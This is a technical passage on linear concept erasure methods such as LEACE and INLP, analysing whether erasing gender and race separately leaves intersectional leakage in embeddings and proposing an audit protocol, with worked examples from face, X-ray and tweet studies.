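The protection does not extend to nonlinear steps. Suppose a coordinate is 0 for all men, +1 for half of the women and −1 for the other half. Both groups have a mean of zero, so the coordinate doesn't improve a linear predictor of gender, but squaring it separates the groups completely. This is why erasing a concept only at a network's input doesn't prevent linear predictors from recovering it in later layers.

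With LEACE, erasing gender and then refitting the race eraser on the result gives the same edit as erasing both together. For a binary label such as gender, LEACE amounts to computing the best linear gender score, predicting every coordinate of the representation from it, and keeping the residuals. Refitting then computes the best linear race score from those residuals. This new score is the original race score minus the part that the gender score predicts, so the gender score and the new race score span the same plane as the two original scores. Removing them in turn therefore leaves the same residuals as a single regression on both, which is joint LEACE.

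This is consistent with the theorems. In whitened coordinates, refitting removes u and then v − ρu, which span the same plane as u and v, so both covariances become zero. In the original coordinates, with four equal cells, this plane is span(a, b). A proof in *LEACE* describes the eraser as an orthogonal projection, with covariance as the dot product. Projecting out gender and then what is left of race is equivalent to projecting out both at once. The paper derives the result for label vectors of any length, so the two labels can be combined into one vector. Erasing gender first, race first or both together therefore turns a given vector into the same edited vector, with the same distortion.

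Order can affect the distortion when the two steps use different kinds of eraser. For example, a developer might use LEACE for gender and an orthogonal projection along the mean difference for race. Either order sends only the span of the two covariances to zero, so an invertible map connects the two results. An unregularised reader retrained on one result can therefore predict exactly what it could on the other. But the two orders move the vectors by different amounts, which can affect a model that isn't retrained.

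Concept scrubbing suggests how much it can matter. When *LEACE* removed part-of-speech information from every layer of the language model LLaMA 7B, the model's text-prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. The loss rose to 3.24 with SAL, an orthogonal projection that hides part-of-speech tags equally well but ignores correlations between coordinates.

Only one experiment with this kind of eraser varied the order of erasure, and it varied the order of languages rather than attributes. Shao, Ziser and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Multilingual Spectral Attribute Erasure*, erased attributes such as gender from multilingual models with a series of projections, each fitted to a different set of languages. They tried starting with all the languages pooled and then treating each one separately, as well as the reverse. Both orders reduced bias about equally well, even though, as they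 point out, a product of projections generally depends on the order of its factors. They suspect that the main bias directions are stable whatever the order. There may be a simpler algebraic explanation. Each step recomputes the covariance on vectors that the earlier steps have already projected, so both orders remove the same subspace as long as every step removes the whole covariance.

### Why none of the three procedures targets the interaction

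Stacking sets only the gender direction to zero, and the other two procedures set only combinations of the gender and race directions to zero. None of these fits involves the interaction direction c. In the earlier three-coordinate example, ρ is zero, so all three procedures give the same result, and the AUROC for Black women against everyone else stays at 0.78.

The data requirements support the same conclusion. Joint LEACE needs the covariance matrix of the representations and their covariance with each label. The gender labels and race labels could therefore come from two separate datasets, even if nobody has both labels, provided that both datasets come from the same population. The interaction direction compares the four combinations of gender and race, so estimating it requires people whose gender and race are both known. The eraser developed by He and colleagues, which removes a sensitive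 attribute within each diagnosis, similarly requires people whose attribute and diagnosis are both known.

The developer can remove c with a different kind of sequence, erasing gender among Black people and then, after refitting, among white people. With equal cells, the two steps remove a + c and a − c, and so also remove c, which is half the difference between them. Shao and colleagues give much the same reason for their separate steps for single languages. A projection fitted to all languages pooled can leave gender predictable within one of them, which is conditional leakage with language in place of race. Ravfogel and colleagues trained each round of INLP on a single profession for a similar reason. Neither group erased gender within race, but their code could be used to do so by changing only the subsets.

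### Why INLP is less predictable

INLP refits its classifier after every round, so it avoids the problem with stacking. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that the product of all its projections is a projection onto the intersection of the classifiers' nullspaces. If a developer runs INLP for gender and then for race on the projected vectors, the same proof applies to the combined series of projections.

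In *Evaluating Debiasing Techniques for Intersectional Biases*, Subramanian, Han and colleagues (2021) erase gender and race jointly. They concatenate the weight matrices of a gender classifier and a race classifier and project onto the nullspace of the combined matrix. The two classifiers need not be orthogonal, so they can be trained in parallel on the same vectors. Stacked erasers also use directions fitted on the same vectors, but they multiply two projections, whereas this method combines the directions first and projects once. The single projection removes both directions whatever the angle between them.

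But a classifier's direction generally differs from the one that must be removed. Guarding gender means sending the difference between the group means, δ, to zero. A least-squares classifier's weights point along Σ⁻¹δ, which differs from δ when coordinates are correlated. In the example with variances 2 and 1, covariance 1 and δ = (1, 0), the weights point along (1, −1), and the best linear score separates women from men by one standard deviation. Projecting out (1, −1) reduces the separation to 0.45 standard deviations. A second round removes the remaining separation, but also everything else, because the data have only two dimensions. LEACE erases gender from the same data and keeps the second coordinate intact. If the interaction had been in that coordinate, INLP would have erased it along with gender.

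In practice, INLP uses many more dimensions than the two that joint LEACE needs. Ravfogel and colleagues used 300 classifiers for BERT's vectors, 100 for word counts and 150 for summed word vectors. The directions INLP removes also depend on which attribute is erased first. Race classifiers trained after gender erasure see different data from those trained before it, so the two orders may run for different numbers of rounds and remove different subspaces, even if both leave gender and race unreadable.

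Haghighatkhah and colleagues found that much of the effect of INLP's extra rounds is unrelated to the attribute being erased. Erasing gender with INLP raised the word vectors' correlation with human ratings of word similarity from 0.373 to 0.489, while a single projection along the mean difference left it at 0.373. Adding random projections to the single one produced the same improvement as INLP.

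Extra rounds are still a poor way to remove the interaction. If INLP's 300 directions were random in BERT's 768 dimensions, they would remove on average 39% of the squared length of any given direction, so c would keep about 78% of its length. Real classifier directions aren't random and could remove more or less. Finding no interaction leakage after INLP doesn't by itself show whether the original vectors contained an interaction.

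### The Utrecht comparison

Zhang (2022), in *Study on Iterative Nullspace Projection Debiasing of Multiple Attributes of Word Embeddings*, a master's thesis at Utrecht University, compared sequential and simultaneous erasure of gender and race directly. It used INLP on word embeddings, with two gender classes and three race classes, and tried four strategies:

- gender first, then race;
- race first, then gender;
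- both at once with independent grouping, where the classifiers predict gender and race as separate labels;
- both at once with intersectional grouping, where they predict the combinations.

Only erasing the two attributes together targets their interaction. With two genders and three races there are six combined groups, whose means can differ in five independent directions. Gender accounts for one of these and race for two, which leaves two interaction directions that erasing the attributes separately or in sequence doesn't target.

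Zhang judged the results by the accuracy of the INLP classifiers, performance on a downstream task and the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which measures how closely two groups of words, such as women's and men's names, are associated with stereotyped topics. The simultaneous strategies tended to give moderate results, while the successive ones tended to give either extremely good or extremely poor results, depending on which attribute was erased first. Zhang gives no effect size for this pattern and calls for further theoretical analysis and more comprehensive testing.

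The finding is consistent with the equality for LEACE, because INLP's directions and number of rounds can change with the order. The second attribute's projections are unlikely to have restored the first, since no linear map can improve the best linear prediction of an attribute. The poor results more plausibly came from incomplete erasure of the second attribute or damage to the vectors.

WEAT scores can also change after projections unrelated to the target. Haghighatkhah and colleagues report that INLP lowered one WEAT score to 0.008, while a single mean projection left it at 0.173, and that adding random projections to the mean projection closed the gap. Differences in WEAT between Zhang's strategies could therefore partly reflect how many directions each one removed. A fairer comparison would remove the same number of dimensions in all four strategies and retrain a probe for the six cells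 after each.

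## How can a test tell interaction leakage from other leakage?

Training a probe to predict each person's cell from the erased vectors can show that some information about cells remains, but not what kind. In a sample with four equal cells, guessing is right for 25% of people, so a higher score on new people shows leakage. If an eraser failed completely on gender and left nothing else, the probe could predict everyone's gender but would get race right only by chance, for a score of 50%. A perfect exclusive-or residue also gives 50%, because it narrows each person down to two cells.

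The three possible residues produce different mistakes, though:

| What the vectors still contain | Four-way accuracy | Cell the probe cannot tell from Black women |
|---|---|---|
| Gender only | 50% | White women |
| Race only | 50% | Black men |
| Interaction only | 50% | White men |

A table of the probe's mistakes is therefore more useful than its accuracy. In real data, the information left after erasure is a mix of interaction leakage and other leakage. An association between gender and race in the data can also raise the probe's accuracy, as can noise from combined groups with few examples, so the test needs a separate control for each.

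### Leftover gender or race signal

LEACE equalises the group means only in the data used to fit it. He et al. estimate that in new data, after whitening, the squared distance between the means for women and men is roughly (d − 1)/(n·p(1 − p)), where d is the number of coordinates, n the number of people in the fitting data and p the share of women. With 768 coordinates and 4,000 people, half of them women, the squared distance is 0.77, and a score along the direction of the remaining difference would have an AUROC of 0.73. With 40,000 people, the AUROC would be 0.58. A real attacker would do worse because it has to estimate the direction from its own data, but the remaining difference can easily be large enough to lift a four-way probe's accuracy above 25%.

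The first control is to run separate gender and race probes on new people. If both probes stay at chance, leftover gender or race signal that they can detect doesn't explain the four-way result.

If the race probe beats chance, comparing the direction of the race signal among women and among men shows whether the leakage comes from the interaction. Testing race among women alone isn't enough, because an ordinary race signal is readable there too. Let b′ and c′ be what remains of the race effect and the interaction direction after erasure. When the four groups are equal in size, the step from white to Black is 2(b′ + c′) among women and 2(b′ − c′) among men. The two steps therefore point the same way if only the race effect remains, and in opposite directions if only the interaction remains.

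A researcher can train a linear race probe on women and then test it on men. An AUROC above 0.5 among the men indicates a shared race signal, and one below 0.5 indicates an interaction. In the earlier three-coordinate example, the women's probe has an AUROC of 0.92 among women and 0.08 among men. If the noise is the same in every direction, the AUROC among men falls below 0.5 exactly when c′ is longer than b′.

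He and colleagues use another control for linear attackers. They refit the eraser on the embeddings to be released, including the test set, but exclude the attacker's training data from the fit. Women and men then have exactly equal means across all the released embeddings, though not necessarily within the test set. This largely rules out estimation error in the eraser as the reason a linear attacker can still recover information within a group.

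### Association between gender and race

Let β be the share of women among Black people minus their share among white people. He and colleagues show that imputation, here guessing race from gender alone, can reach an AUROC of at most

1/2 + |β|/2,

which they call the imputation ceiling.

With the cell shares from the earlier unequal example, a group of 1,000 people has 400 white men, 400 white women, 120 Black men and 80 Black women. Women are 40% of the Black people and 50% of the white people, so β is −0.10 and the ceiling is 0.55. If women were 75% of the Black people and 25% of the white people, the ceiling would be 0.75, even with no information from the representation.

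The ceiling also applies to some readers that use the representation. Suppose the vectors contain no information about race among people of the same gender. Any score for race then has an AUROC of 1/2 + β(A − 1/2), where A is the probability that a random woman scores higher than a random man, counting ties as half. This cannot exceed the ceiling, because A lies between 0 and 1. An AUROC above the ceiling therefore proves conditional leakage, but not necessarily interaction leakage, because a leftover race signal can also push the AUROC above it.

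The direct way to exclude imputation is to compare only people of the same gender. The conditional AUROC of He and colleagues does this, averaging the AUROC for race among women and among men and weighting each by its number of Black–white pairs. For the same 1,000 people, the calculated values are:

| | Black–white pairs | One race probe per gender | One shared score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 80 × 400 = 32,000 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
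| Men | 120 × 400 = 48,000 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Conditional AUROC | 80,000 | 0.64 | 0.49 |

The last column shows the women's score applied to everybody. The average looks like chance because the two groups' results cancel out, which is why He and colleagues recommend reporting each stratum (here, each gender) as well as the average.

### Two audits that leaky vectors can pass

He and colleagues criticise two common checks. In one, the data's custodian confirms that a linear probe performs at chance on the data used to fit the eraser. After LEACE, the probe's AUROC on that data is always exactly 0.5, so the check passes every time.

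In-sample testing can overstate interaction leakage among the four cells. Marginal erasure sets the estimated gender and race effects to zero but leaves the estimated interaction, which sampling error makes nonzero even when the true interaction is zero. With 768 coordinates and 1,000 people per cell, a score along that spurious direction would separate Black from white women in the same data with an AUROC of about 0.73. A researcher who tests on the fitting data could therefore find perfect marginal erasure and strong interaction leakage when neither is real.

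The other audit compares an attack on the erased vectors with the imputation ceiling, which is what the label alone achieves. If the attack doesn't beat the ceiling, the custodian concludes that the vectors add nothing. But an ordinary AUROC for race also compares Black women with white men and Black men with white women. After erasure, the attack can rank these mixed pairs so poorly that the overall AUROC falls below the ceiling, even when it ranks people within each gender well. In the three-coordinate example, the ceiling and the attack's AUROC for race are both 0.50, so the audit passes, although the AUROC within each gender is 0.92. The chest X-ray embeddings of He and colleagues passed both audits but still revealed which patients with the same diagnosis had chest tubes.

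### Noise from small cells

A useless score rarely has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 in a small sample. The standard formula for rank comparisons gives its AUROC a standard error of √((m + k + 1)/(12mk)) for groups of m and k people. With 20 Black women and 100 white women, this is 0.07, so values between 0.36 and 0.64 are unsurprising. With ten times as many of each, the range narrows to 0.46–0.54.

To build the control, a permuted-label null, the researcher shuffles the race labels among women and, separately, among men in the probe's training data, then retrains the probe and tests it on the true labels. Repeating this many times gives the range of scores that arise by chance. He et al. set their detection margin at the 97.5th percentile of these scores or 0.02 above chance, whichever is larger. The margin was 0.023 above chance for photographs of faces and 0.079 for the X-rays, where one gender-race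 group was very small.

Shuffling race labels within each gender preserves the size of each combined group and the association between gender and race. It destroys every link between the vectors and race among people of the same gender, including any race signal that doesn't depend on gender. A result above this null therefore rules out noise but doesn't by itself establish an interaction.

### Accuracy, F1 and description length

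Many debiasing papers report neither AUROC nor results by stratum. *Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi, 2022) reports ΔF1, the probe's F1 score minus that of always guessing the majority class. F1 combines precision, the share of a probe's positive calls that are correct, with recall, the share of actual positives that it finds. The paper gives ΔF1 for two binary attributes and for their four combinations, but the binary and four-way numbers are not directly comparable.

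However, ΔF1 for gender and ΔF1 for the four gender and race cells are on different scales. If the classes are balanced and F1 is averaged equally over them, always guessing one class scores 0.33 with two classes and 0.10 with four. If the vectors reveal gender perfectly and nothing else, ΔF1 for gender is 0.67. For the four cells, it is 0.40 if the probe guesses race at random, but only 0.23 if it labels everyone Black. The vectors contain the same information in all three cases. ΔF1 for the cells can therefore be small even when the leak is large, and a larger ΔF1 for the cells than for gender doesn't measure the interaction.

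Minimum description length, or MDL, measures how easily a probe learns the labels. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine that Alice has the representations and the labels, Bob has only the representations, and Alice must send him the labels in as few bits as possible. In the version they call online coding, she proceeds in blocks:

1. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels at the cost of guessing, which is log₂K bits each for K classes.
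2. Both train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. Alice uses the probe's predictions to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability q costs −log₂q bits.
4. They retrain on the larger set and repeat until Bob has every label.

The total number of bits needed to send the labels is small if the probe learns from few examples. Accuracy doesn't always show how many examples the probe needed. In one layer of the language model ELMo, Voita and Titov's probe was more accurate on tags randomly assigned to words (96.3%) than on real parts of speech (93.7%), but sending the random tags took 302 kilobits, compared with 173 for the real ones.

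*Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (2021) also uses the online code to test debiasing. The total code length depends on the order of the data, so *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) averages it over ten random reshuffles.

MDL values, like F1 scores, are not comparable between two-class and four-class tasks. Encoding the labels of n people by guessing takes n bits with two classes and 2n with four. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi report MDL values of about 234 for each single attribute and 468 for the combinations after applying their own method. This doubling comes from the number of classes and doesn't mean that the combinations are twice as well hidden.

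Unequal cell sizes are another problem because a probe can lower its loss without using the vectors. In the population of 1,000, a probe given only the cell sizes has a loss of 1.72 bits per person, 14% below the two-bit baseline. A better baseline is the loss of the best constant prediction. In *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, Pont and Garth (2026) score a concept by how much a probe improves on that loss, and optionally divide the improvement by the baseline loss to put different concepts on one scale. This removes the effect of cell size, but a perfect gender signal would still score 100% for gender and 50% for the four cells.

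A probe can also find a usable signal but save few bits. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* describes a binary classifier that always gives the correct label a probability only slightly above one half. If that probability were 51%, the classifier would be right every time but save only 3% of the bits. A probe with a strong penalty on large weights could behave this way on vectors that erasure has shrunk. AUROC would detect the signal because it depends only on the order of the scores.

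### The choice of reader

A reader of the representation who already knows a person's gender is most likely to benefit from interaction leakage. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) offer a general way to measure what such a reader gains from the representation in *Conditional probing*. They train one probe on the known variable and the representation, train another on the known variable alone, and subtract the second probe's performance from the first's. When gender is the known variable, the subtraction removes imputation, which is what a probe can predict from gender alone.

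But if both probes are linear, as they were in Hewitt and colleagues' experiments, the method cannot detect pure interaction leakage. Once an eraser has guarded both attributes, the erased vectors have zero covariance with race and with gender. A logistic regression's best prediction of race from gender alone is a linear function of gender, because gender is binary. The vectors therefore also have zero covariance with that prediction's errors. If the vectors are added as inputs with zero weight, no small change in their weights lowers the loss, and because the loss is convex, no large change does either. Adding the vectors therefore doesn't improve the probe, however strong the interaction is.

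A single linear probe misses the interaction because it must use one direction for both genders, while the interaction requires opposite directions. He et al. note the same restriction in their own linear attacker, though in their experiments some information remained for it to detect because they erased only one attribute. Training a separate linear probe for each gender, or adding the product of gender and each coordinate as extra inputs, removes the restriction.

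A multilayer network that receives gender can learn those products. It can also use nonlinear race information, which LEACE isn't guaranteed to remove, so its success among women isn't enough to show an interaction. To tell the two apart, one can train a second network without gender and score both networks separately among women and among men. If the second does equally well, the leak is ordinary race information. If receiving gender improves the race predictions, and gender can't be predicted from the representation, the gain is evidence of an interaction.

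Even this distinction becomes less clear when the cells have different sizes. Making the residue ten times as strong in the earlier unequal population gives cell means of +1 for white men, −1 for white women, −3.3 for Black men and +5 for Black women, with noise of variance 1. Black and white people both average zero, so race is linearly guarded. But Black people lie mostly at the two ends of the line, so a nonlinear probe can identify them.

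A four-way linear classifier can also find them by dividing the line into four intervals. In this example, it assigns the labels "Black man" and "Black woman" to 82% of Black people and 3% of white people. Race can therefore be predicted from the labels, although no linear race probe improves on a constant guess.

*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* proves a general version of this. When each cluster of people shares one value of the attribute, and linear boundaries can isolate the clusters, the labels from some multiclass linear classifier reveal the attribute almost completely. This is possible because choosing the highest of several linear scores is a nonlinear step. The paper also proves that a yes-or-no classifier's answers reveal no more about the attribute than the vectors' guardedness allows. That theorem assumes the vectors are guarded even against predictors with only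 two possible output probabilities, which LEACE doesn't guarantee. In the paper's experiments on biographies, classifiers with four to eight classes recovered gender completely when trained to expose it.

This result limits the four-way probe's use as a test, because the probe is a multiclass classifier and may expose race or gender rather than their interaction. A system that sorts people into many occupations could also reveal an attribute that every linear gender or race probe misses, so auditors should probe the system's output labels as well as its vectors.

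None of these readers shows that a deployed model uses the information. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) makes this point about probes in general, and proposes removing the information and measuring how the model's behaviour changes. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compares INLP, mean projection and LEACE for this purpose. One of its controls removes random directions instead, and the other restores the removed information to see whether performance recovers. For an interaction, a researcher could remove c′ after marginal erasure and check whether the model's decisions about Black women change more than they do after a random removal of the same size. Even if the deployed model doesn't use the information today, a later model or an attacker could use it if it remains available.

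### A protocol

The data splits, permutation null and intervals below follow He and colleagues, and the other steps follow from the calculations above.

1. **Split by person.** Put all texts or images of one person in the same set. Use one set to fit the eraser, another to train the probes and a third to test them.
2. **Balance the cells before fitting the eraser.** Sample equal numbers from the four cells in all three sets. Balancing only the test set creates false marginal leakage: in the earlier unequal population, it would move the women's mean from 0 to 0.20 and the men's to −0.12. To audit an eraser already fitted on unbalanced data, keep its cell shares in the test set. He and colleagues accept as few as 20 people per class in a test stratum, but an AUROC of 0.55 stands out from chance only with about 260 people in each cell.
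3. **Run the marginal probes.** Rescale the erased vectors to equal variance, then train linear and multilayer probes for gender and for race. Record any result above chance as ordinary leakage.
4. **Run the within-stratum probes.** Train separate probes for race among women, race among men, gender among Black people and gender among white people. Score each linear probe on the opposite group as well, and compare multilayer probes with and without the other attribute.
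5. **Run the four-way probe.** Report which cells it confuses as well as its accuracy.
6. **Build the null.** Shuffle one attribute within each value of the other, retrain and repeat several hundred times. He and colleagues used 20 shuffles for the X-rays, too few to locate a 97.5th percentile precisely.
7. **Plant a known interaction.** Before erasure, shift Black women and white men one way and the other two cells the opposite way by a chosen distance, and find the smallest shift that the probes detect. A null result can exclude only interactions larger than that.
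8. **Give intervals for each cell.** Resample people rather than texts within each cell, and report an interval for every stratum's AUROC and every cell's recall. Correct for the number of comparisons, and repeat the whole procedure with new splits, because resampling the test set doesn't capture the variation from retraining the eraser and the probes.

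## What has been measured on real embeddings?

No published study appears to have trained a new probe for combinations of gender and race after INLP or LEACE. The closest experiments each differ from that test in one respect. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi probed combinations of age and gender in tweets. A study by He and colleagues used LEACE, but erased only one attribute of each pair and tested whether it could still be detected among people who share the other.

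In the tweets, an older debiasing method left more information about the combinations than the age and gender probes can account for, and a newer method left almost none. After LEACE, neural networks could still predict the erased attribute easily, even without being given the second attribute, so most of this leakage is not interaction leakage. It is also unclear whether real embeddings contain an interaction direction outside the span of the gender and race directions.

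### Age and gender in tweets

The tweet experiment dates from 2022 and uses BERT, which is old by the standards of current models. Its dataset, PAN16, labels each tweet with its author's gender and age group, both binary. The researchers fine-tuned BERT to detect whether a tweet mentions another user, then trained a multilayer probe on the resulting vectors to predict age, gender and the four combinations of the two.

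They compared plain fine-tuning with two debiasing methods. AdS (adversarial scrubbing) trains the encoder against a second network trained to predict the protected attributes. FaRM (Fairness-aware Rate Maximization) is their own method, which they tested in two variants. The table shows how many points the probe's F1 score is above the score from always guessing the majority class. The last column is calculated, not measured, and is explained below.

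| | Age | Gender | Four combinations | Combinations, calculated from age and gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned BERT | 14.9 | 16.5 | 20.7 | 18.2 |
| AdS | 2.2 | 1.6 | 9.1 | 1.9 |
| FaRM, N-partition | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| FaRM, 1-partition | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The previous section showed that two-class and four-class F1 scores are on different scales, so 9.1 and 2.2 can't be compared directly, but other figures in the paper allow a fairer comparison. In one table, the gender score for untreated BERT vectors of biographies is 45.2 points above the baseline. In another, the accuracy is 99.6% and the majority share is 53.9%, a gap of 45.7 points. The two gaps are nearly equal, so the F1 score seems to be the version that equals accuracy. The code lengths in the previous section, which are twice as long for the combinations as for each attribute, also suggest that the four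 combinations are nearly equal in size.

On that reading, the AdS probes correctly predicted age for 52.2% of tweets, gender for 51.6% and the combination for 34.1%. If the age and gender predictions succeed independently of each other, both are right for 0.522 × 0.516 = 26.9% of tweets, which is 1.9 points above guessing. Even if the few tweets that reveal their author's age were the same ones that reveal gender, the gain over guessing would be only 2.7 points, well below the measured 9.1. An exclusive-or residue would produce the measured gain if the probe could tell young women and older men from young men and older women 68% of the time. Before debiasing, the same calculation gives 18.2 points against a measured 20.7, so almost all the information about combinations then came from age and gender separately.

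This is the best hint so far of interaction leakage in real text, but it is not conclusive. The calculation assumes that the age and gender probes detected all the information about each attribute. An encoder trained against an adversary may hide age only from networks similar to that adversary, so the four-way probe could have detected ordinary age information that the age probe missed. The four-way probe's errors would show whether it detected this or interaction leakage, but the paper reports only its overall score, without an interval.

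The paper's code lengths for AdS don't help either. They are 231.5 for age alone and 118.5 for the combinations. Each combination includes the person's age, so for the same people the second number can't be half the first.

### Why FaRM did not need labels for the combinations

FaRM left almost nothing for the four-way probe, although neither variant uses a label for the combinations. The method relies on the coding rate, the number of bits per vector needed to store a set of vectors with a tolerated error ε:

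R = ½ log₂ det(I + (d/ε²)M),

where d is the number of coordinates and M is the average of zzᵀ over the vectors z in the set. The rate is high when the vectors spread out in many directions. To erase gender while training for a task, FaRM adds a penalty to the task's loss. The penalty is the coding rate of everybody together minus the average rate of women and men taken separately, multiplied by a weight λ. Because the logarithm of a determinant is a concave function, this difference is never negative, and it is zero exactly when women and men have the same matrix M.

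With age and gender as the two attributes, neither the N-partition variant nor the 1-partition variant has a group for young women. The N-partition variant adds one penalty for age and one for gender. The 1-partition variant computes a single penalty over four overlapping groups (young, old, women and men) and splits each author between two of them, so a young woman counts half as "young" and half as "women".

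Substituting the half-memberships into the formula leaves the matrix M of each group unchanged and makes the 1-partition penalty half the N-partition one. The two variants are therefore the same method and differ only in the weight λ. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi report that, with a single protected attribute, results hardly change for λ between 0.0001 and 1, so the gap between 0.7 and 0.0 is probably due to chance.

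The penalty doesn't rule out an interaction. For example, one coordinate, unrelated to the others, could be +1 for young women and older men and −1 for everyone else. Its square is 1 for every author, so it adds the same amount to M in every group and doesn't increase the penalty. The same is true of a coordinate that is +1 for all women and −1 for all men, so the formula doesn't guarantee that even gender alone is erased. Something other than the formula must explain the good results.

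The most likely explanation is that training discarded nearly everything the task did not need. BERT was updated throughout, and the task only required it to keep information about whether a tweet contains a mention. An ablation by Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi supports this. When they applied the same penalty to word vectors with no task to preserve, the 300-dimensional vectors collapsed to two dimensions and a gender probe's accuracy fell to 49.8%. They report that most of the information was lost, including gender.

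Task training alone doesn't have this effect. In the single-attribute experiments, fine-tuning BERT to detect mentions raised the gender score from 7.4 points to 15.1. Adding the penalty removed both single attributes and their combinations from the tweet embeddings, while the F1 score for detecting mentions fell only from 88.6 to 87.0 or 86.4.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi conclude that robustly removing several attributes also helps prevent leakage about their combinations. This fits their own experiment, but it doesn't carry over to LEACE, which makes the smallest possible change and so keeps whatever it doesn't have to remove to erase the labelled attributes. It also doesn't carry over to embeddings that have to serve many tasks, because they can't discard everything irrelevant to one task.

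### What neural networks read after linear erasure

The same paper measured how much gender information survives INLP in BERT's vectors for the biographies. A multilayer probe predicted gender correctly for 99.6% of people before erasure and 94.9% after. On vectors from FastText, a simpler word-based model, INLP lowered the probe's accuracy further, from 98.9% to 67.4%. For the tweets whose "race" label stands for dialect, a network's accuracy fell from 87.7% to 69.5% in a balanced sample. The biography experiment in *LEACE* erased gender alone and tested for it with logistic regression, so it can't show how much gender information a network could have recovered.

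FaRM reduced the network's accuracy at predicting gender from the BERT biographies to 55.6%, close to the 53.9% majority share, but accuracy at predicting the profession dropped from 80.9% to 55.8%. INLP had kept profession accuracy at 77.8%. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* also reports, in its own comparison, that FaRM erased gender strongly but made the embeddings substantially less useful. The loss was small for the dialect tweets, where race and the sentiment to be predicted were unrelated in the sample.

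*TEMPER* (2026), a paper on face recognition, reports results for LEACE with real labels for gender and for four ethnic groups. The attackers' balanced accuracy, which weights every group equally, was as follows:

| Attacker | Gender (chance 50%) | Ethnicity (chance 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 48.0% | 26.0% |
| Nearest neighbours | 95.4% | 81.1% |
| Neural network | 96.0% | 89.5% |

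The group means agreed to thirteen decimal places on the training data, so the eraser worked as designed. It removed one of 512 dimensions for gender and at most three for ethnicity.

The two tests used different sets of photographs, but if both rates held for the same faces, a network would get both gender and ethnicity right for at least 85.5% of them, compared with 12.5% for guessing among the eight combinations. This would not require an interaction between gender and ethnicity. Users who can train a neural network on a system's vectors can recover the combinations by recovering each attribute separately, so a four-way probe that uses a network would mostly measure how well it recovers the individual attributes.

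*TEMPER* also tried keeping only the 22 strongest components of the face embeddings before applying LEACE. The network's accuracy then fell to 55.5% for gender and 31.0% for ethnicity. Truncation caused nearly all of this drop, since adding LEACE changed accuracy by at most 1% for gender and 4% for ethnicity. As with FaRM, removing the attributes also made the embeddings much less useful. At one false match per thousand comparisons, the share of genuine matches that the system recognised fell from 97.6% to about 80%.

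### Pairs of face attributes after LEACE

He and colleagues ran the largest test of conditional leakage. They used CelebA, a collection of 202,599 photographs of 10,177 celebrities with forty yes-or-no attributes, and embedded the photographs with four general-purpose image models: CLIP, DINOv2, SigLIP and MAE. Before the main experiment, they chose 100 pairs of attributes and set aside 80% of the celebrities. They kept the 85 pairs for which each of the four combinations had at least 100 images in every test set.

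For each pair of attributes, He and colleagues erased one with LEACE and kept the other. They then took celebrities who were not used to fit the eraser and trained attackers on them to recover the erased attribute. Some attackers also received the other attribute as input, and the researchers scored these only on comparisons between people who share it.

| Attacker | Given the second attribute? | AUROC for the erased attribute |
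|---|---|---|
| Linear, on the eraser's own fitting data | No | 0.500 |
| Linear, on new people | No | 0.538–0.554 |
| Linear, on new people (CLIP only) | Yes | 0.579 |
| Neural network, on new people | No | 0.863–0.903 |
| Better of linear and network, on new people | Yes | 0.860–0.900 |

The last row, the main result, shows that LEACE left between 91.5% and 97.3% of the conditional leakage in the original embeddings. The row above it is just as high, so giving the attacker the second attribute did not help it. Most of what He and colleagues measured is therefore nonlinear information about the erased attribute on its own, of the kind that *TEMPER* found for gender and ethnicity.

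An interaction between the two attributes could still contribute to it. If one coordinate contains the exclusive-or of the attributes and another contains the second attribute, a network can combine them and recover the first attribute exactly. He and colleagues deliberately left the second attribute readable, so a network could get it from the embedding without a separate input. Their figures don't separate this route from other nonlinear signals. Erasing both attributes would make this route harder to use, though a network might still recover the second attribute nonlinearly.

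The linear attacker's 0.579 also doesn't measure the interaction, because a linear attacker that must use one direction for both groups can't detect a pure interaction (see the previous section). Apart from estimation error, this attacker can exploit only the association between the two attributes, and only because the second attribute is still readable.

Among the one-third of pairs with the strongest associations, the linear attacker on CLIP embeddings scored 0.619. Part of its success comes from estimation error, which also explains why linear attackers with no extra information scored slightly above chance on new people. He and colleagues did not train separate linear attackers for each group, which could have detected an interaction.

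He and colleagues also say that the attributes are not sensitive and serve only as proxies. The most strongly associated pair is smiling and high cheekbones, and others combine heavy makeup with earrings or big lips with a goatee. A few pairs combine gender with attributes such as bangs or black hair, but CelebA has no label for race. Since the embeddings from all four models kept nonlinear traces of what LEACE erased, it is reasonable to infer that image embeddings often do. However, these experiments don't measure how far the mean embedding for Black women departs from the sum of a gender effect and a race effect.

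### Chest tubes

He and colleagues' hospital case is smaller but closer to a real data release. It uses 19,237 chest X-rays from Dunedin Hospital in New Zealand. The erased attribute is a chest tube, a sign of past treatment, and the attribute the hospital wants to keep readable is a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). The two are strongly associated. A collapsed lung appears in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without.

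On embeddings from RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays, the conditional AUROC for the tube after LEACE was 0.771 (95% interval 0.744 to 0.797). Logistic regression alone reached 0.606. As with the face embeddings, much of the remaining information was detectable only by neural networks.

Part of the 0.606 is estimation error. When He and colleagues refitted LEACE on the embeddings to be released (the control described in the previous section), the linear attacker's AUROC fell from 0.608 to 0.564 among patients without a collapsed lung and from 0.604 to 0.530 among those with one. The two lower figures are the cleanest available measurement of the linear information that LEACE leaves within groups for structural reasons.

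These values come from an analysis that He and colleagues added after the main experiment, and they reported no intervals for them. Each value is about 2.9 standard errors above chance by the rank formula from the previous section, though this ignores repeated images of the same patient. The dataset also has only 170 images of a tube without a collapsed lung. The other two image models gave similar values, from 0.526 to 0.576.

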